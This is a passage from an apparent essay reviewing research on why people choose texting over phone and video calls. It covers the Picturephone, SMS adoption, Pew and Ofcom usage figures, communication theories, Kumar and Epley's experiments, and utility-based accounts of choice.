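His explanation is mostly about quality and convenience. The sound was worse than on a telephone, and one popular program delayed it by 290 milliseconds, against a recommended limit of 150. Users who gave up on the sound had to make an ordinary phone call as well to hear each other. The picture was often the size of a postage stamp, jerky and blurred, and callers didn't seem to make eye contact because the camera sat apart from the screen. Installation was fairly complicated, and a call could then take 20 seconds to set up. Finally, callers couldn't assume that the other person had video, which is the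 same problem Rohlfs described.

The Picturephone and its successors were a poor test of whether people want richer media, because none of them delivered the extra cues properly. They had more kinds of cue than a telephone, but a frozen smile or a voice out of step with the lips might confuse people more than seeing no face at all.

Bell also considered social obstacles, such as having to look presentable at all times or not being able to read email during a dull call without others noticing. He acknowledged that these might ultimately matter more than the technology. He still expected people to use video calls regularly within another decade, but said he didn't want to bet on it.

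### What the later success of video calls shows

Bell's second forecast held up much better. By 2011, Schmalensee had software for two video services on his computer and saw no reason to care which would win, because he could use either. Skype and Apple's FaceTime had made video calls familiar by then, and laptops and phones came with cameras. When Covid closed offices and schools in 2020, millions of people began holding meetings and lessons by video, and many firms kept meeting that way after their offices reopened.

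The videophone's failure in 1970 therefore did not reveal a lasting dislike of video. Elton had already pointed out in 1991 that a class of products fails only if every product in it fails. *On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) includes among the lessons of the videophone that growth often takes longer than people expect.

The later success of video calling doesn't vindicate Molnar either. He predicted that video would displace the telephone, but people who could make a free video call at any moment went on making ordinary calls and sending messages. Elton thought that much of the value of video conferencing lay in meetings that would otherwise happen late, without someone important, or not at all. The pandemic was an extreme case of this. A grandmother who video calls her grandson because she can't travel shows that she prefers video to not seeing him, but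 she may still want an ordinary phone call with her dentist's receptionist.

In business, too, audio alone competed well with video for a long time. Elton reports that American revenues in 1989 were $380 million for audio conferencing and $203 million for two-way corporate video conferencing. He adds that companies had already committed large sums to video by the time laboratory research showed how little the picture contributed. Similarly, Kinney and Watson found that pairs of students finished their tasks about as fast by telephone as face to face. People seem to value the extra cues for some purposes and happily do without them for others.

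### An afterthought that spread

Engineers designed SMS, the short message service, in the 1980s as a small part of GSM, the European standard for digital mobile phones. Messages had to be short because they travelled in spare capacity on the phones' signalling channels. The planners expected people to receive far more messages than they wrote, and thought the likely uses were paging and notices, such as voicemail alerts. The first text message, in December 1992, was a Christmas greeting that an engineer in Britain typed on a computer because ordinary handsets could not yet send texts.

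SMS avoided nearly every obstacle that the Picturephone met. People bought mobile phones to make calls and got texting with them, so nobody had to buy a separate device or persuade anyone else to buy one. Texting still depended on other people having it, but they too had bought phones to make calls. In Britain, the networks did not let customers text people on rival networks until 1999, and use grew quickly once they did. A text was also often cheaper than a call, which mattered a lot to teenagers with prepaid phones.

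A market researcher in 1990 could have correctly ranked SMS, based on its properties, as the leanest medium on a phone, and Guo and Turner's students later agreed with that ranking. The mistake was to assume that people would therefore rarely use it.

### The Pew survey

Pew Research Center's *Americans and Text Messaging* reports a telephone survey of 2,277 American adults in the spring of 2011. When asked how they preferred others to contact them on their mobile phones, 53% of people who text chose a call, 31% chose a text, and 14% said it depended on the situation. Yet texters sent or received an average of 41.5 messages a day, while phone owners made or received about 12 calls.

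A message and a call are different units, so these counts don't show that people say one thing and do another. Two friends arranging dinner might exchange six texts or make one call. The averages of 41.5 messages and 12 calls work out to about three and a half messages per call, so if a typical text exchange was longer than that, people had more calls than text conversations. Heavy users also pulled both averages well above the medians, which Pew Research Center gives as 10 texts a day for texters and 5 calls for phone owners. Pew attributes the heaviest texting to 18- to 24-year-olds, who averaged 109.5 messages a day.

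Pew's question was also about being contacted, and people may prefer a different medium when they contact others. Ana might want her brother to call when he needs to reach her, since a call gets her attention, but prefer to text him when she has news. Also, about half of the messages counted for each person are ones that other people chose to send. Pew's wording, about someone who needs to reach you, may have made people think of urgent matters. And because Pew surveyed people by telephone, it probably missed some of those who least like answering calls.

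(There is a further puzzle about who answered. Pew's summary says that the question went to people who text, but its detailed chapter gives the same percentages for all mobile phone owners. More than a quarter of owners never texted and would presumably have wanted calls, so the second reading would make texters themselves look keener on text.)

When Pew compared each person's preferences with their use, the two agreed fairly well. Among people with more than 50 texts a day, 55% preferred a text and 27% a call. Those heavy texters also averaged 30.2 calls a day, while people with ten texts or fewer averaged 8.2. Texting had not simply replaced calling for the heavy texters, who communicated more by both means.

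### Messages and calls in Britain

British records cover a longer period and count use directly instead of relying on memory. Advanced Television's *Research* (2023), which reports figures from the regulator Ofcom, shows that SMS and MMS (picture) messages fell from 151 billion in 2012 to 36 billion in 2022. Over the same decade, messages sent through WhatsApp and other online services rose from 100 billion a year to more than 1.3 trillion. People had switched from one way of sending text to another, largely because the apps charged nothing per message. Someone who saw only the SMS and MMS figures could wrongly conclude that people had tired of texting.

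Britons also spent more time on mobile calls, which rose 29% from 132 billion minutes in 2012 to 170 billion in 2022. This fits poorly with the idea that people texted because they wanted to stop talking, although some of the extra minutes moved from landlines and some came from the pandemic. The rise had ended before 2022. Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2023* (2023) records a fall of 16.4 billion minutes in that year, which puts the 2021 total at about 186 billion.

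The decline has continued. Ofcom's *Communications Market Report 2026* (2026) gives 149 billion mobile call minutes for 2025, down 6% in a year and about a fifth below 2021, though still above 2012. SMS and MMS use also fell, from 38 messages a month per subscriber in 2022 to 21 per subscription in 2025. On an average day in May 2025, 74% of online adults used WhatsApp, up from 64% a year earlier. WhatsApp also carries voice and video calls, which the call minutes exclude, so the recent fall in calling may partly reflect people moving their calls to apps.

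Price explains much of the move from SMS to apps, but less of the choice between typing and talking, because many British phone plans had included unlimited calls for years by 2022. A smartphone owner can message, ring or video-call the same friend on the same device at about the same cost. The old obstacles to the Picturephone no longer apply, yet people still type a great deal.

Stated preferences had also shifted toward messaging by then. In Ofcom's 2023 research, 58% of UK adults said they would rather go a day without mobile calls than without their favourite messaging apps. That doesn't clearly show a preference for text, since people who give up mobile calls can still make calls through the apps. Message counts also don't show whether people type to control their words, to have time to answer, or to keep their voice from revealing their feelings.

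## Why did people choose text?

A text message differs from a phone call in at least three ways that might matter to Ana. She can rewrite the news before her brother sees any of it, he can read it when he finishes work, and neither will hear the other's voice. Low prices and a large network helped texting spread, but someone whose phone plan covers both calls and texts still has to choose between them. Control, asynchrony and less social exposure could each explain why she chooses the text.

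Other media combine the three differently. In a live chat with her bank, a customer can reword a question before she sends it, but she can't leave it until tomorrow because an adviser is waiting. A voice note can wait until tomorrow, but the listener can hear the speaker's voice shake. Someone who texts so she can answer later should therefore be fairly happy with voice notes, while someone who texts to hide a shaky voice will probably hate them.

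In 1999, Dennis and Valacich rated media on several capabilities, two of which matter here. Rehearsability is how well a medium lets the sender fine-tune a message before sending it, and reprocessability is how well it lets the receiver go back over the message later. The three middle columns of the table give their ratings, and the last column shows whether the medium carries a voice.

| Medium | Speed of feedback | Rehearsability | Reprocessability | Voice heard? |
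|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face talk | High | Low | Low | Yes |
| Telephone | Medium | Low | Low | Yes |
| Live chat | Medium | Low to medium | Low to medium | No |
| Voice mail | Low | Low to medium | High | Yes |
| Email | Low to medium | High | High | No |

These are the judgements of two researchers, and some are out of date. Most chat apps now keep the whole conversation, so chat would score higher for rereading today. But no medium scores best in every column, so Dennis and Valacich thought it was a mistake to call face-to-face talk the richest medium overall.

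Researchers have run experiments on how the three features affect what people do with text once they are using it. But the evidence about why people choose text is nearly all self-report, in which people explain their choices or say what they would choose.

### Control

On the telephone, Ana has to produce each sentence while her brother listens. If she blurts out that she can't face another Christmas like the last one, she can apologise, but she can't unsay it. In a text, she can delete the sentence before sending it. Texting also lets her decide when the exchange begins and, to some extent, when it ends. She can let a text conversation lapse, whereas she needs an excuse to get off the telephone.

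*Theories of Computer Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations* (Walther, 2012) reviews the best-known account of what people do with this control, the hyperpersonal model. Walther, a communication researcher, proposed the model in 1996 to explain how people who communicate by text can form warmer impressions and closer relationships than people who meet in person. That would be odd if fewer cues simply meant less contact. His explanation has four parts.

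The first is the sender, who sends only the cues she wants others to have. She doesn't have to show what she looks like, and nobody sees her interrupt or look away at the wrong moment. Walther calls this selective self-presentation, and it need not involve lying. In one experiment, people who tried to make an online partner like them apparently succeeded by agreeing with the partner about hamburgers.

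The second part is the medium, which gives a writer time to edit, delete and rewrite. Pauses that would be awkward in conversation go unnoticed. She can also concentrate on the wording because she doesn't have to watch the other person's face or manage her own expression.

The receiver then fills in whatever is missing. If the first clues are favourable, he tends to fill the gaps generously and idealise the writer. The last part is feedback. He answers her as the charming person he imagines, she lives up to it, and each exchange strengthens the impression. (This last step doesn't actually require text. Walther took it from a 1977 experiment in which men talked to women by telephone after seeing a photograph that they wrongly believed showed the woman. Those who expected an attractive partner behaved differently, and so, in response, did the women.)

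Walther (2007), in *Selective self-presentation in computer-mediated communication*, tested whether people use the chance to edit by recording students as they typed. Each student expected to join an online discussion with a prestigious professor, an unappealing high-school student, or another college student about whom they knew only a name. The more desirable the partner, the more the students deleted, backspaced and inserted, but they did not spend longer on the messages. Raters found messages with more editing more affectionate. Contrary to the overall editing pattern, men writing to a male high-school student edited more, and wrote more warmly, than men writing to a male professor or peer. Walther suggests that these men expected an unpleasant exchange and overcompensated.

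The experiment is good evidence that people edit more when they care how they come across. It doesn't show that they would choose text so that they can edit, because everyone had to type.

Comparing email with voice mail comes closer to isolating the effect of editing, since both let the other person answer later. Scott and Fullwood (2020), in *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, describe an experiment by Duthler in which students asked a professor for a meeting. Independent judges found the emailed requests more polite than the voice mails. Duthler credited asynchrony, which gave the students time to plan and edit. But voice mail is asynchronous too, so the difference probably came from the chance to revise, unless hearing themselves speak flustered the students who left voice mails.

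The evidence for the rest of the model is mixed. In an experiment that Walther describes, people who received personal disclosures by chat felt closer to the other person than people who heard them face to face. They were also more likely to think that the other person had confided in them because of their relationship. But Scott and Fullwood cite one meta-analysis that found no difference in how much people reveal about themselves online and face to face, and another that found they reveal more in person. In several experiments where strangers got to know each other, those who met face to face liked each other better than those who typed. Writers also don't always use their control well. For example, spelling mistakes on dating sites make people seem less attractive and less intelligent.

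The model also fits strangers better than it fits Ana and her brother. He has decades of other evidence about her, and if he thinks first of last year's quarrel, he may not fill the gaps generously.

However, the belief that the control will help them is enough to explain why people choose text. Scott and Fullwood report a study by Joinson in which people with lower self-esteem preferred email to talking in person when they had something risky to say, such as asking for a pay rise. In another study, participants thought they would have more luck getting a date online than offline. These are stated preferences and beliefs, and they would be reasons to choose text even if it didn't improve people's chances.

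A more awkward problem is that people also call to gain control. Tretter and Diefenbach (2020), in *Emotion and Interaction Control*, asked 194 German-speaking participants to imagine sharing good or bad news, choose among seven ways of doing it, and explain their choice. Some preferred a slower medium for bad news because it gave them "more time to accurately phrase the message as intended". One liked being able to delay answering or ignore a reply. But others wanted a live conversation because it "disables the other from preparing a strategy", or because they could justify themselves immediately.

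Ana gains control over her words by texting but gives up some influence over how the conversation goes after that, and calling does roughly the reverse. A researcher who says only that people want control can therefore explain either choice afterward, but can't predict it without knowing what they want control over.

### Asynchrony

When someone makes a telephone call, they pick the moment, and the other person has to stop what they are doing or decide to let it ring. Robert and Dennis (2005), in *Paradox of Richness*, treat attention as something a message requires from its receiver. A meeting requires the most, because the receiver has to be in a certain place at a certain time. A call fixes only the time, and an email fixes neither.

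Email requires little attention from the receiver, which is a drawback for the sender because the receiver may skim the message or never open it. A visitor who comes in has your attention, at least for a while. Robert and Dennis therefore expect senders to favour live media for urgent messages. A parent with a sick child, for example, will call even if the other parent is in a meeting.

Robert and Dennis argue that live conversation also makes it harder to think, because people who agree to talk are more motivated to follow an argument but less able to work through it. They cite a meta-analysis of 241 studies in which social presence made people faster and more accurate at simple, familiar tasks but slower and less accurate at complex ones. This makes their argument plausible, but they offer no new data to show that it holds for communication.

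Dennis and Valacich also describe drawbacks of quick feedback, one of the properties that make a medium rich. To get it, people must find a time when everyone is free. Once a medium makes quick replies possible, people come to expect them, and someone who has to respond at once is more likely to fall back on habit and stereotype. Texting can create the same expectation. If an app shows that Ana's brother has read her message, she may wonder after ten minutes why he hasn't answered.

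People may therefore value the option of delay more than delay itself. Two teenagers who text all evening are using the medium almost as live chat, but either can stop for dinner without explaining. Walther had originally suggested that asynchrony makes online groups more sociable because members who don't have to finish by the end of a meeting have time for small talk. But other researchers soon found plenty of sociable talk in live chat and games. Players of one online sword-fighting game made more social and emotional remarks than remarks about the game, even during duels. So the appeal of chatting with friends by text doesn't seem to depend on long gaps between messages.

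### Conveying information and converging on a meaning

Dennis and Valacich proposed media synchronicity theory as a replacement for media richness theory, and later expanded it with Robert Fuller. They define synchronicity as a state in which people work together at the same time with a common focus. They distinguish two processes that almost any shared task involves.

Conveyance is passing on information, followed by time to think about it. The people involved don't all need to look at the same thing at once or agree. Convergence is reaching a shared understanding of what the information means and making sure everyone knows they have reached it. The theory predicts that media low in synchronicity, such as email, work better for conveyance, and media high in synchronicity, such as meetings, work better for convergence.

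The directors who disagree about buying Corporation X show how this differs from media richness theory. Daft and Lengel would have them meet, because the matter is equivocal. Dennis and Valacich would agree that they have to meet eventually, but would add that each director knows things the others don't. The finance director has studied the factory's costs, and the sales director has talked to the customers. If they exchange this information aloud in an hour-long meeting, they will miss much of it while preparing their next remarks. They would do better to write it down, give everyone a few days to read it, and then meet to compare conclusions.

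On this account, rehearsing and rereading matter more when a message is long, complicated or equivocal. A sender who might be misunderstood has more reason to choose her words carefully, and a puzzled receiver has more reason to reread them. In media richness theory equivocality is a reason to talk, but here it is also a reason to write. These reasons can conflict, because media that allow careful rehearsal tend to bring slower feedback. Dennis and Valacich therefore doubted that any single medium would be best for a whole task, and recommended switching media as the work moves from one process to the other.

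This helps explain some of the findings that conflicted with media richness theory. Markus's senior managers may have used email for equivocal matters because much of the work on them is conveying information. The aerospace employee who chose email for anything "sticky" wanted a record, which is useful because people can go back to it. Dennis and Valacich also expected groups to need less live contact as their members got to know each other, so siblings should be able to manage more by text than strangers. Ana could text her brother the news and her reasons, then call a day later to talk about what it means for the family.

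The evidence for the theory is weaker than its plausibility might suggest. In *Virtual teams in and out of synchronicity*, DeLuca and Valacich (2006) studied teams whose members worked apart and concluded that email and bulletin boards may suit conveyance, while meetings and calls may be more desirable for convergence. This is encouraging, but their conclusion is cautiously worded and Valacich was assessing his own theory. Kinney and Watson's pairs were much slower when they typed, as one would expect from the theory, but they agreed about as well in the end.

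Media synchronicity theory is also a theory of performance. It predicts which medium will work best for people who want to understand each other. Dennis, Fuller and Valacich acknowledged that they had not specifically addressed situations in which some people want to control how others take part. Ana may be in that situation. If she texts because she doesn't want to discuss the matter, it helps her that texting makes convergence hard.

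### Social exposure

Texting protects Ana in two ways. It hides her feelings from her brother, who can't hear that she is close to tears, and it hides his from her, since she can't hear him go quiet.

O'Sullivan (2000), in *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me*, argued that people in relationships choose media to manage the impressions they make. He asked participants to imagine situations in which the news was good or bad and reflected on either themselves or their partner. Their preference for mediated channels over face-to-face talk was stronger when the news was bad, such as when they had to confess a mistake or accuse their partner of one. O'Sullivan called this the buffer effect, in which the medium puts some distance between the sender and a distressing reaction.

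Tretter and Diefenbach used very similar situations twenty years later, though with "the other person" in place of a partner, and did not find the effect. Face-to-face talk was the most popular choice for good and bad news alike, and the differences between the four situations could easily have been chance (p = 0.147). If anything, the differences ran the other way, with about 67% of answers favouring meeting in person for bad news and about 56% for good news.

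Tretter and Diefenbach suspect that people overestimated how willing they would be to face an unpleasant conversation. They may well be right, but O'Sullivan's participants were also imagining the situation, and they admitted to wanting the buffer. The two groups may have differed because O'Sullivan asked about partners, or because by 2020 people had come to disapprove of confessing by text. Some of the later participants chose to meet because doing so shows that the matter is serious, so the choice of medium was itself part of their message, apart from any cues it carried.

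More surprisingly, in all four situations more participants chose to write, by email, text or instant message, than to call, although media richness theory holds that the telephone is the next best thing to meeting. When they had to tell someone about their own failings, 26% chose writing and 1.4% chose the telephone. Familiarity may explain part of this, as the participants used instant messaging more often than the telephone. Even so, many people seem to prefer either the full exposure of meeting or the slight exposure of writing to a telephone call.

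In *Texters not Talkers*, Rettie (2007) interviewed 32 British mobile phone users at length, collected 24-hour diaries of their communication, and examined their phone bills and text messages. She identified two types of user. Talkers enjoy phone calls but text when it is convenient. Texters are uncomfortable on the phone and prefer to text, which Rettie connected to their difficulty in presenting themselves as they would like during a call.

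The interviews and diaries are self-reports, but the bills and messages record what people did, and most studies of motive lack such records. With only 32 people, Rettie's study can't show how common phone aversion is, and other researchers might prefer to see a scale where she saw two types. Still, Rettie argued that texting gave people who dread calls a connection at a distance that they could not enjoy by telephone. So a Talker who texts a friend may be replacing a call, while a Texter might not get in touch at all if he couldn't text.

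People may well overestimate how awkward a call would be, but even a mistaken fear can determine which medium they pick.

### Anxious texters and lonely callers

Reid and Reid (2007) asked 158 people in an internet questionnaire about their social anxiety, their loneliness, and whether they preferred to text or talk on a mobile phone. Anxious people preferred to text, while lonely people preferred to call.

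Lonely participants also thought texting was a less intimate form of contact, while anxious participants thought it was better for expressing themselves and being intimate. Anxious participants therefore saw texting as more than a way to hide. Perhaps someone who spends a call worrying about how she sounds has little attention left for saying what she feels. A lonely person may miss hearing another voice, and so value a call partly for the exposure that an anxious person wants to avoid.

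These beliefs accounted for 36% of the variation in how much people liked texting and 16% in how much they liked calls. Once Reid and Reid controlled for them, anxiety and loneliness had much less influence. That fits the idea that anxiety leads people to think better of texting, and that they text more as a result. But a single questionnaire can't show which came first. People who have always texted because calls frighten them may come to find texting intimate after having most of their close conversations that way.

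The result makes it hard to describe what people in general prefer. Suppose half of an assistant's users are anxious and half are lonely. In the formula from Ana's ten choices, let the gap a − b be 2 for each anxious user, who then texts 88% of the time, and −2 for each lonely user, who then texts 12% of the time. Together they text half the time. A model that fits a single gap to all of them will estimate it as 0, which wrongly implies that users have no preference when each of them has a strong one.

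If 60% of the users are anxious, the overall share of texts rises to 58% and the fitted gap to about 0.3. No user has a mild preference for texting, even though the result looks like a mild general preference. The average would also change if more lonely people started using the assistant, even if no one's preferences changed.

Reid and Reid measured degrees of anxiety and loneliness, and plenty of people are both anxious and lonely. Such a person might long for a call and dread making it. She could text on Monday and call on Friday without being inconsistent, since her choice might depend on which feeling was stronger that day. Even an average of her own choices would leave that out.

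### When the other person wants something else

Control, asynchrony and exposure affect both people in a conversation, and what helps one can hurt the other. Tretter and Diefenbach give the example of someone who sends bad news by text to avoid the receiver's reaction, although the receiver would have liked to see what the sender really felt. One of their participants valued delay because it let them read an answer when ready for it, while another said waiting for a reply "would drive me crazy".

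Some senders do think of the other person. Participants in the same study chose slower media to give the receiver time to take in the news or work out a response, and one worried that a facial expression might hurt the receiver. Others chose live conversation for the receiver's benefit, so that they could ask questions. A few wanted to make sure the other person had to face the problem. A considerate sender and one who is avoiding a scene could therefore send the same text, word for word.

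In 1984, Lengel and Daft looked for a difference between senders and receivers and found almost none. But they asked managers about business messages, where both sides may want much the same thing. In a family, the two sides can want different things. Ana's brother might be grateful that he could read her news alone, or hurt that she didn't ring. If he reads it and then rings her, a count of their messages and calls will show one of each, even though Ana wanted only to text and her brother wanted only to talk.

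## Were people better off for choosing text?

Someone who texts because she expects a call to be awkward may be wrong about the call. Researchers can test this by asking people how they expect a call or a message to go, assigning them to one or the other, and then asking how it went. In the best experiments of this kind, people who talked felt closer to each other than people who wrote, and no more awkward. But these were friendly conversations meant to bring people closer, and the researchers took little account of the benefit of replying when it suits you.

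### Calling an old friend

Kumar and Epley (2020), in *It's Surprisingly Nice to Hear You*, asked 200 students how it would feel to get back in touch with an old friend by telephone or by email. The students expected the call to be more awkward, rating it 6.66 on a nine-point scale against 4.89 for the email, and 67% said they would rather write. Most chose the more comfortable option even though, on average, the students expected the call to leave a stronger bond, by about 1.3 points, and to make them feel more reconnected, by about 1.7.

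Kumar and Epley then assigned students at random to call or to email. The callers reported a stronger bond than the emailers, as the students had expected, but they felt no more awkward. On average, then, a student who emailed to avoid awkwardness gave up some closeness without feeling any less awkward.

Averages can mislead, though, because students who got the medium they preferred felt less awkward than those who didn't. If calling and writing were equally awkward overall, calls must have been somewhat more awkward than emails for students who preferred email, and less awkward for those who preferred to call. For example, if calling added half a point of awkwardness for the two-thirds who preferred email, it must have reduced awkwardness by about a point for everyone else. So the students who dreaded calling may have overestimated how awkward a call would be and still been right that they,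 personally, would find it harder than an email.

Only 103 of the 200 students completed the follow-up questionnaire. Kumar and Epley compared their predictions with those of the 97 who didn't and found no significant differences. If anything, the students who dropped out had expected less extra awkwardness from a call (1.39 points, against 2.13). This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how things went for the students who dropped out. Someone who kept putting off a dreaded call would have had nothing to report. The comparison also combines students assigned to call with those assigned to write, so it would miss a tendency for reluctant callers to drop out more often than reluctant writers.

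### Talking to strangers

Unlike an email, a call carries a voice and happens live. In their second experiment, Kumar and Epley made every conversation live. They had 151 pairs of strangers, some of them students and some from the wider community, chat by text, voice or video. The partners asked and answered five questions meant to help strangers get close quickly, and they knew that getting close was their task.

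Voice built more connection than text, but adding video to voice made no difference, whereas media richness theory predicts that video would help. The advantage of voice over text is also weak evidence for the theory, because the strangers rated how close they felt, not how well they understood each other. Social presence theory fits the results better, although it also predicts a benefit from video.

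Kumar and Epley repeated the experiment with 146 new pairs and got much the same result. They also asked other people to predict how such a conversation would go. Some considered only one medium, and others considered all three side by side. The table shows average ratings of the bond's strength, again on a nine-point scale.

| | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by people who considered one medium | 5.18 | 5.04 | 5.10 |
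| Predicted by people who compared all three | 4.64 | 5.82 | 6.14 |
| Reported after a real conversation | 5.66 | 6.24 | 6.16 |

After the real conversations, bond ratings were 0.58 points higher for pairs who talked than for pairs who typed, a modest difference. The ratings varied so much that a randomly chosen talking pair would have a stronger bond than a randomly chosen typing pair only about 61% of the time.

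People who considered a single medium predicted about the same bond whichever it was, so they missed the benefit of voice entirely. People who compared the media expected the bond to be 1.18 points stronger with voice, about twice the real difference. They underestimated the bond from a text chat by a full point, and from a voice chat by less than half a point. Whether people undervalue talking therefore depends on how you ask them, and it's hard to say which question is closer to how they choose in real life. Ana may well weigh a call against a text before she tells her brother she isn't coming home, but she probably just types when she answers a friend's message.

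In another follow-up, 52 people compared typing to a stranger with talking to one. Much like the students, they expected talking to be more awkward (4.65 against 3.25) but to build a stronger bond (6.17 against 4.04). Yet they showed no clear preference. Kumar and Epley suspect the choice felt too hypothetical because these people had no real conversation coming up.

Another possible explanation is asynchrony. An email gives the writer far more time to think than a live text chat does. If the students wanted email partly for the delay, their preference for writing should fade once the delay is gone, as it did here. This is only a guess, since writing to an old friend differs from writing to a stranger, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the experiments with strangers can't rule it out, because nobody in them could wait until the next day to reply.

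Kumar and Epley mainly measured connection and awkwardness, and largely didn't measure the time and control people lose by talking instead of writing. If a student emails an old friend at midnight, after finishing an essay, and the friend reads the email over breakfast, both benefit from choosing their own time, which neither rating would capture. The results also don't carry over easily to bad news. Ana isn't trying to build a bond with her brother, and if she texts to limit her social exposure, she may not want to feel closer to him that evening.

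Reynolds, a writer for the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, thinks individual differences need more study. A voice note might suit a shy person who hates phone calls, and a long email exchange might let two people engage more deeply because neither has to reply immediately. These suggestions have no data behind them, but they fit Rettie's account of Texters.

Evidence from daily life is weaker. Kumar and Epley also asked 256 people how they had spent the New Year weekend of 2017 and how lonely they had felt. Those who spent more time talking were slightly less lonely (a correlation of −0.18), while time spent on text was unrelated to loneliness. But about ten of the twelve and a half hours of talking were face to face, so the result may show only that people with company over New Year feel less lonely than people without it.

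### Messages that sound different to the reader

Ana could also be wrong about how well her message will come across. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, ran five experiments on how well people convey emotion and tone without gesture, emphasis or intonation. They concluded that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by email.

Two of the experiments suggest that the cause is egocentrism, by which Kruger and colleagues mean the difficulty of setting aside one's own point of view when judging someone else's. Suppose Ana adds "I'm sure you'll all manage without me" to her text. She means it as a joke and hears it as one when she rereads it. Her brother can't hear her tone of voice and may take it as a reproach.

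This weakens one of the best reasons for choosing text. Editing helps Ana only as far as she can tell how a sentence will sound to someone else, and rereading it ten times may not help if she hears the same tone each time. She can choose her words more carefully than she would on the phone, but her brother may still be more likely to misunderstand her. How much that harms her depends on how he responds. He might ask what she meant, which she could clear up in one more message, or he might say nothing and brood.

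*The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) argues that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate, so she may be too confident that her brother will get the joke. Kruger and colleagues had found no difference between friends and strangers, so it isn't clear that closeness makes the problem worse by email. Still, the support for channel expansion theory comes largely from people's own ratings of a medium, and if close friends overrate how well they understand each other, some of the richness they find in email may be overconfidence.

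The psychologist Nicholas Epley co-wrote all three papers, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the findings would add more than another from the same group.

### The utility that drives a choice and the utility that follows

Economists usually infer how much people value something from their choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) called the value inferred this way decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a decision. They contrasted it with experienced utility, the pleasure or distress the outcome brings, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century.

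Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't care which toaster he uses. The toasters have the same decision utility for him, but using one is a much worse experience. Someone with a good memory could end up in a similar position by never trying the alternative. If Ana always texts, she won't find out that calls are easier than she fears.

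Kahneman and colleagues also distinguish predicted utility, a person's belief about how an outcome will feel. The students who preferred email seem to have gotten this prediction wrong. Their choice was sensible given the awkwardness they expected, but they expected too much of it.

Experienced utility can mean instant utility, which is how someone feels at a given moment, or remembered utility, which is how she rates the whole episode afterwards. Kahneman and colleagues report that remembered utility mostly follows the average of the most intense moment and the last one, and that the length of the episode hardly matters. Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier tested this on colonoscopy patients, who rated their discomfort every minute. The patients' later ratings of their total pain correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and only 0.03 with the procedure's length. In a second study, of 682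 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for half the patients. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients remembered the procedure more favourably.

Conversations might work in the same way. Imagine that Ana's call would last ten minutes, with discomfort of 8 out of 10 at its worst, 5 on average and 2 by the end. If she texted, she would feel a steady 4 for the three hours until her brother replied. The peak-end rule is

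remembered discomfort = (peak + end) / 2

This gives 5 for the call and 4 for the text, so she would remember texting as the easier option. Kahneman and colleagues calculate total utility by adding up the moments, which makes the text far worse, at 180 × 4 = 720 compared with 10 × 5 = 50 for the call.

The numbers are invented, and the evidence for the rule comes from studies of film clips and medical procedures. But people in those studies generally chose to repeat whichever episode they remembered as better, so Ana might go on texting even after plenty of experience with both. The rule also affects how to read Kumar and Epley's results, because they asked people about their conversations afterwards and so measured what people remembered. They might have found something different if they had asked every minute.

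Kahneman and colleagues add that experienced utility is the right standard only where someone has separately judged that it is what matters. Ana might think it more important to tell her news in her own words than to feel good while telling it. If so, learning that a call would have felt nicer wouldn't show that she was wrong to text.

### When choices are a poor guide

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) draws a related distinction between revealed preferences and normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests. The two often match, as when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The paper identifies five conditions that make them more likely to differ, using evidence mostly from US retirement saving.

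The first is passive choice. At four companies where employees had to sign up for a savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after they were hired. When the companies enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, the figure was between 86% and 96%. The employees' real interests are unlikely to have changed that much with the enrollment rule. Some texting is similarly passive, since the box for typing a reply is right below the text a person has just opened.

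Complexity, another of the conditions, applies less well. Choosing between a call and a text is simpler than choosing among the 8,454 mutual funds Americans could buy in 2005, although predicting how a brother will react may be just as hard. Third-party marketing probably matters even less, because the same phone companies sold both calls and texts.

Limited personal experience is a much bigger problem for some people than for others. Most adults have made thousands of calls and should have a fair idea of what they are like. People who avoid the phone have less to go on, and so does anyone thinking of ringing a friend after years of silence. Kumar and Epley's first experiment studied that kind of unusual call, and people may judge their everyday calls more accurately.

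The last condition is intertemporal choice, in which the costs and benefits come at different times. Many people give extra weight to whatever is happening now. In the model that Beshears and colleagues use, a person multiplies everything in the future by a number β, which is less than 1. They illustrate it with an investment that costs 4 and later returns 6, with β at ½. Suppose instead that a call would cost Ana 4 units of discomfort and bring 6 units of closeness afterwards. In October, both are in the future:

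−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = 1

The result is positive, so she plans to call. In December, with the phone in her hand, the discomfort is immediate and counts in full:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

So she texts, which would explain why Ana said in October that she would rather call and then didn't. According to Beshears and colleagues, such a person has two competing sets of revealed preferences, and we can't tell from her choices alone which set represents her interests.

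Economists call this present bias, and it differs from the problem Kumar and Epley found. Their students overestimated how awkward a call would be, but Ana in this model predicts everything correctly and still texts. Telling her that calls are less awkward than people think would help if she had made the students' mistake, but would probably do nothing if she is present-biased. She may also have had a good reason to change her mind, such as hearing in December that her brother was in a foul mood.

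Beshears and colleagues suggest six ways to learn about people's interests when their choices are unreliable, and admit that none is ideal. One is to build a model that estimates errors and preferences together, but the two are hard to tell apart. Another is to look at average behaviour, on the theory that individual mistakes cancel out. That works only if people err about equally in both directions. If most people overestimate how awkward a call will be, the average will contain the same mistake.

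They also recommend giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time someone pays a fee, the chance of paying it again the next month falls by a third. The early fees were mostly mistakes, and people learned from them. By this standard, if people still text after years of doing so, that is fairly good evidence that texting suits them. But card holders can see a late fee on their bill, while people who text have no similar way to learn that they missed a pleasant call.

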